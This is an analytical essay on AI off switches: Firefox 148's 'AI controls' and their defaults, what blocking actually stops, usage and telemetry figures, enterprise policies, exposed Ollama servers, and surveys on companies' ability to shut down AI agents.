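Product data and surveys partly show how common stop controls are and how many people want them, which incident reports can't. In the months after Mozilla added an off switch for AI to its Firefox browser, about 1% of users turned off all its AI features. In a 2026 survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, 79% had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent. Both figures are easy to overinterpret, because the first depends on how Mozilla counts its users and the second on what the survey question counted as a shutdown.

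### How Firefox's switch works

In December 2025, Mozilla's new chief executive, Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, announced that Firefox would become a "modern AI browser". Many users objected, and he promised them a "real kill switch" within months, according to Tangermann, in *After Outcry, Firefox Promises “Kill Switch” That Turns Off All AI Features*. Mozilla released the switch in Firefox 148 on 24 February 2026 and called it "AI controls".

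Firefox's AI controls first covered five features. Four run on the user's computer: translating web pages, describing images in PDF files, suggesting tab groups and listing the key points of a linked page. The fifth is a sidebar for hosted chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Users can set each feature separately. The table follows Firefox product manager stef's explanation in *Try out AI controls in Firefox (Nightly)*.

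| Setting | Does the user see the feature? | What happens to a local model |
|---|---|---|
| Available | Yes, but it does not run until the user opts in | Firefox does not download it yet |
| Enabled | Yes | Firefox downloads it at first use |
| Blocked | No | Firefox deletes any copy it has downloaded |

A single switch in Firefox, "Block AI enhancements", blocks all the browser's AI features, any that Mozilla adds later, and the pop-ups that advertise them. Users can then make exceptions, for example to keep translation. Mozilla promises in *AI controls are coming to Firefox* that updates will not change these choices.

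According to Mozilla's *Block generative AI features with Firefox AI controls*, the Firefox switch does not block older machine learning that classifies or ranks things, or anything that websites and search engines do, so somebody who blocks everything in Firefox can still get an AI summary at the top of a search page. The switch also stops browser extensions from using the AI that Firefox provides, but an extension can still send text to an outside AI service.

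Switching the block on and off again can lose a user's earlier choices. In Mozilla's published source code, turning on the block also blocks features that the user had enabled. Turning it off makes every feature available again, except those the user has enabled in the meantime. Features that the user had blocked individually beforehand seem to become available too. A team building a similar switch could avoid this by saving the individual settings first and restoring them afterwards.

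Turning on the block in Firefox also requires the user to confirm in a window that lists the features they will lose, while turning it off requires no confirmation. One user on Mozilla's forum called the window a "scare screen" and compared it to the tricks of big technology companies.

This reverses the rule for emergency stops on machines, which must work with a single action and require a deliberate restart. Asking for confirmation does little harm in a browser, because nothing dangerous happens while the user reads the list, and someone who relies on image descriptions may want the warning. But a team that copies the design for an agent should move the confirmation to the restart.

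### Whether Firefox blocks AI by default

Press reports disagree about whether Firefox's AI features are on by default. According to heise online's *Firefox 148 brings central AI control and new web standards*, the AI block is on by default. Privacy Guides' *Firefox 148 Releases with Promised AI Killswitch Feature* also describes the features as blocked until the user opts in. PhoneArena's *Firefox is getting an upgrade you'll definitely wish your default browser had* reports that most of them are enabled by default.

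Mozilla instructs users who want to block AI to turn the switch on, so the block is off by default. The AI features are initially available, which means that users see them but have to opt in before they run. Privacy Guides was right about the opt-in but wrong about the block. PhoneArena was right that people who want no AI have to take action, but the features are not enabled just because they are visible.

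Translation is a partial exception because it has no separate "enabled" state in Mozilla's code. Requesting a page translation in Firefox apparently counts as opting in.

Some users think Mozilla should not call its AI features opt-in. Tangermann quotes one who argued that the features are "clearly opt-out" if a kill switch is the official control. Others asked Mozilla to turn on the block by default and let people who want AI turn the block off.

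Mozilla's developers replied on Mastodon, through the account firefoxwebdevs, that the features are off until the user activates them. They wrote that some people don't count this as opt-in because the buttons are still visible, and that the new controls can remove the buttons too. According to 80 Level, Mozilla developer Jake Archibald had already conceded in December that people disagree about what "opt-in" means.

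Firefox users have to opt in to run the AI, but they see its buttons and pop-ups unless they opt out, so both sides of the argument are partly right. A user in Mozilla's forum suggested a good way to end it by asking people for their preference when they install the browser. Firefox would then depend less on a default that one group or the other dislikes.

Hidde, a former Mozilla employee, welcomes the switch and considers most of the features sensible. But he objects that the switch protects only the person who uses it, not others who may suffer from biased summaries or bad chatbot advice. He wants clearer opt-ins, honest warnings about risks and a promise never to turn a feature back on once a user has turned it off.

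The issue-tracker assistant has a similar problem. Only the maintainers can switch it off, although it reads and answers what people write in their bug reports. A checkbox that sends a report straight to a person would give those people a choice, and the maintainers would learn how many want one.

### Hiding a feature and stopping its code

An off switch can hide a button, stop the function behind it from running, delete the model, or remove the program code. A user can easily check only whether the button is hidden.

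Firefox's block does the first three. According to firefoxwebdevs, in *AI Controls (formerly 'kill switch') are landing in today's Firefox Nightly*, Mozilla chose the word "block" because a disabled feature would normally leave a grey button behind, whereas a blocked one disappears. The block doesn't remove the code, which has to stay in the browser so that users can turn the features back on from the same page. Some users in the forum wanted the code removed too and asked for AI features to be separate extensions.

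For most purposes, deleting the model is enough, because the code can't summarise a page without it. Deleting the model also frees disk space. Removing the code would also protect against faults in the code and against a later update that turns it on by mistake, but Mozilla would have to maintain a second version of the browser or turn each feature into an extension.

One forum user asked whether the block also erases data a feature has already collected, such as the names of tab groups or the contents of visited pages. The question has become more important since Mozilla began testing Smart Window, an assistant that can use a user's open tabs and browsing history if the user allows it. Smart Window can store "memories" drawn from chats and browsing, and Mozilla's code has a separate button to delete them all. For users who want the memories deleted, pressing that button before blocking the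 feature is safer, because the block may leave them in place.

The same distinctions apply to the AI switches in code editors such as Visual Studio Code and Zed. Hiding the suggestions is enough for a programmer who only finds them distracting, but a programmer whose client forbids sending code to a hosted model needs a switch that stops the requests, including those from third-party extensions. If the editor's switch works like Firefox's, it won't stop those extensions, so the programmer has to check each one.

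Network traffic is better evidence of whether a kill switch works than the settings page. In *Thin Line*, Quabeck (2026) examined Firefox's switch with Wireshark, which records network traffic, and decrypted the results. A team can test its own product by comparing the traffic with the switch on and off. This test would miss a model that runs on the same machine, because it needs no network, so the team also has to check which processes are running and whether the model file is still on the disk.

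### How many Firefox users turned AI off

In *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both*, Enzor-DeMeo (2026) writes of Firefox's AI kill switch that "almost nobody used it." About 1% of users turned AI off completely in the months after the launch, and 3% turned off particular features. Firefox has around 200 million monthly users, according to The Next Web's *Firefox’s AI kill switch exists. Only 1% of users have flipped it*. If the percentages refer to these users, about two million people turned AI off completely and another six million turned off particular features.

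The people who demanded the switch may be the same people who used it, so The Next Web's conclusion that people wanted the option but did not want to use it doesn't follow. The Mastodon discussion of the launch had 159 participants, some of whom were pleased with Mozilla. Even if a thousand times as many people had been angry, the two million who used the switch could include them all. Dash (2025) had asked Mozilla for such a button the previous November, while predicting that only a tiny percentage of people wanted it.

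The 1% figure probably somewhat understates how many Firefox users reject AI. Mozilla's count relies on telemetry, usage reports that the browser sends back and that users can turn off. People who distrust AI may be especially likely to turn them off. One participant in the Mastodon discussion shared a configuration that disabled both generative AI and telemetry.

This can't change the result much unless a large share of users have turned telemetry off. Suppose 5% of users send no reports and a fifth of them have blocked AI. The true share would then be:

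0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%

That is almost double the reported figure but still small. Even if every hidden user had blocked AI, the total would be just under 6%.

Which users are counted matters as well. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that the 1% covers both phones and desktop computers, but Mozilla's instructions for the AI controls cover only the desktop version. If half the users counted were on phones and had no such switch, 2% of those who could use it would have done so. The figure also leaves out people who moved to another browser. Several users in Mozilla's forum said they were leaving for LibreWolf, a version of Firefox without the AI features.

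Many people also never open a settings page, so someone who ignores the AI buttons looks the same in these figures as someone who likes them. Most of the features were off by default, so The Next Web is wrong to write that the other users "left everything on". The share of users who enabled each feature would measure demand much better, but Enzor-DeMeo doesn't give it. He himself warns against concluding that people love AI.

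A software team may learn more from the differences between features than from the total. Enzor-DeMeo said most people found translation useful and were more likely to turn off features that felt closer to generative AI. He suspects that people dislike AI that creates things. But Mozilla's help page also classes translation as generative AI, so a simpler explanation is that people keep features that solve a problem they have. Few people need a name for a group of tabs as urgently as they need a translation of a page they can't understand.

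At launch, Mozilla could count uses of the main switch but not changes to individual features. It began recording those in version 149, after sopsal (2026) asked for this in *Add granular telemetry for AI Controls preference changes*. A team that adds an off switch should decide before the release what it wants to learn from the switch. For the issue-tracker assistant, the maintainers could record which function somebody turned off and offer an optional box for the reason. They would learn more from three people who said they turned off automatic replies because the replies were rude than from the percentage of people who turned them off.

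Enzor-DeMeo concludes that having the option to turn AI off matters most, even to people who never use that option. He may be right, but the usage figures can't show it. To test the claim, Mozilla would have to compare trust in the browser between users who know about the switch and users who don't. He also has an interest in this conclusion because his company is building more AI features and can point to the switch when people complain. The figures do show that a switch can be worth building for a small minority of users, since here that minority is two million people.

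Enzor-DeMeo also mentions that Mozilla's own bug triage relies on an older kind of machine learning, which sorts things and doesn't write text. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, therefore already uses a classifier for part of the issue-tracker assistant's job.

### Who can switch off a local model

Firefox puts AI models on many private machines, but an organisation can centrally control the AI features on all the computers it manages. Mozilla's *AIControls* describes a policy file in which an administrator sets each feature to available or blocked and can lock the setting so that employees can't change it. Blocking a feature this way also deletes its local model from each computer.

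The administrator can block features by name or block everything by default and list exceptions. The second method is safer because it also covers features added later. Since the launch, Mozilla has added Smart Window, speech recognition and custom widgets to the list of features. An organisation that had blocked only the chatbot sidebar would have had to notice each addition and decide whether to block it.

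The policy works because the organisation already manages the computers. No comparable control exists for the many Ollama servers that people run themselves and leave open to the internet. Security companies such as SentinelOne and Censys scan the internet for these servers. They send a short request to a great many addresses and record which ones reply as Ollama does. Because an open Ollama server accepts requests from anyone, the scans can also collect a list of its models and whether those models can call tools.

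A scan like this counts reachable servers, some of which may be idle. It can count one machine several times if the machine's address changes, and it may include decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. It misses every server behind a firewall, so it can't show how many people run models locally or what share of them do it carelessly.

A model that can call tools can write a command in the right format, but another program has to carry it out. A stranger who finds an open server with such a model can reach the owner's files or e-mail only if the owner has connected a program that acts on the model's commands and that outsiders can also reach.

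Nobody can repair or stop all these servers from one place. Ollama's developers can publish a fixed version, but on Linux the owner has to install it. A scan finds a server's address, which often doesn't identify the owner. A hosting company can warn or disconnect its own customers, but it can't do anything about a computer in somebody's office. A well-meaning stranger could delete the models through the open interface, but this would probably be illegal in many countries, and the owner could download them again the same day.

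### Surveys of companies and the public

The software company Kiteworks surveyed 459 data security and compliance professionals about their organisations' controls. ITPro reports that 79% said their organisations lacked a tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. Kiteworks' researchers had predicted 60% for 2026.

If the respondents were a random sample of such professionals, the true figure would probably lie between 75% and 83%, so chance is a smaller problem than the survey's wording. To stay out of the 79%, an organisation needs a tested control that works in real time on an agent in the middle of a task. An organisation with a good but untested switch counts towards the 79%, as does one with no switch. An organisation that runs no agents may well count too.

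The survey suggests that few organisations have practised stopping a malfunctioning agent, and without practice they can't know how long it would take. It does not show that four-fifths of them would be helpless, since many could presumably revoke a key or shut down a server. The maintainers of the issue tracker could move from the four-fifths to the other fifth with a single successful stop drill.

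ITPro says the gap is widening, but the comparison is between a forecast and a result, so it shows that Kiteworks's researchers were too optimistic. Only an earlier survey that asked the same question could show that the situation had got worse. ITPro also cites the figure when discussing small companies, although the figure covers all respondents.

Kiteworks has some interest in an alarming result, because worried readers are more likely to buy security software. Respondents have a reason to understate the problem, since few people like to admit that their own organisation is unprepared. Some of the 96 may have counted a written plan as a test.

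Surveys of the public measure opinions, which can differ widely from behaviour. Enzor-DeMeo cites a 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which about half of US adults used AI chatbots, up from a third two years earlier. In the same survey, 59% were not confident that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. These shares add up to about 109%, so at least about 9% of adults must use chatbots without that confidence.

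The 1% of Firefox users who blocked AI isn't directly comparable with that 59%, because Pew asked Americans about companies, while Mozilla counted what its users worldwide did with a few browser features. Most of those features run on the user's own computer, so a person who distrusts AI companies has less reason to block them. Expressing distrust in a survey also takes almost no effort, whereas blocking a feature takes a visit to the settings page and may mean losing a translation tool.

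A team will learn little about whether its users want an off switch by asking them whether they trust AI. It would learn more by releasing the switch, making it easy to find, and counting separately those who see it, those who use it and those who later change their minds.
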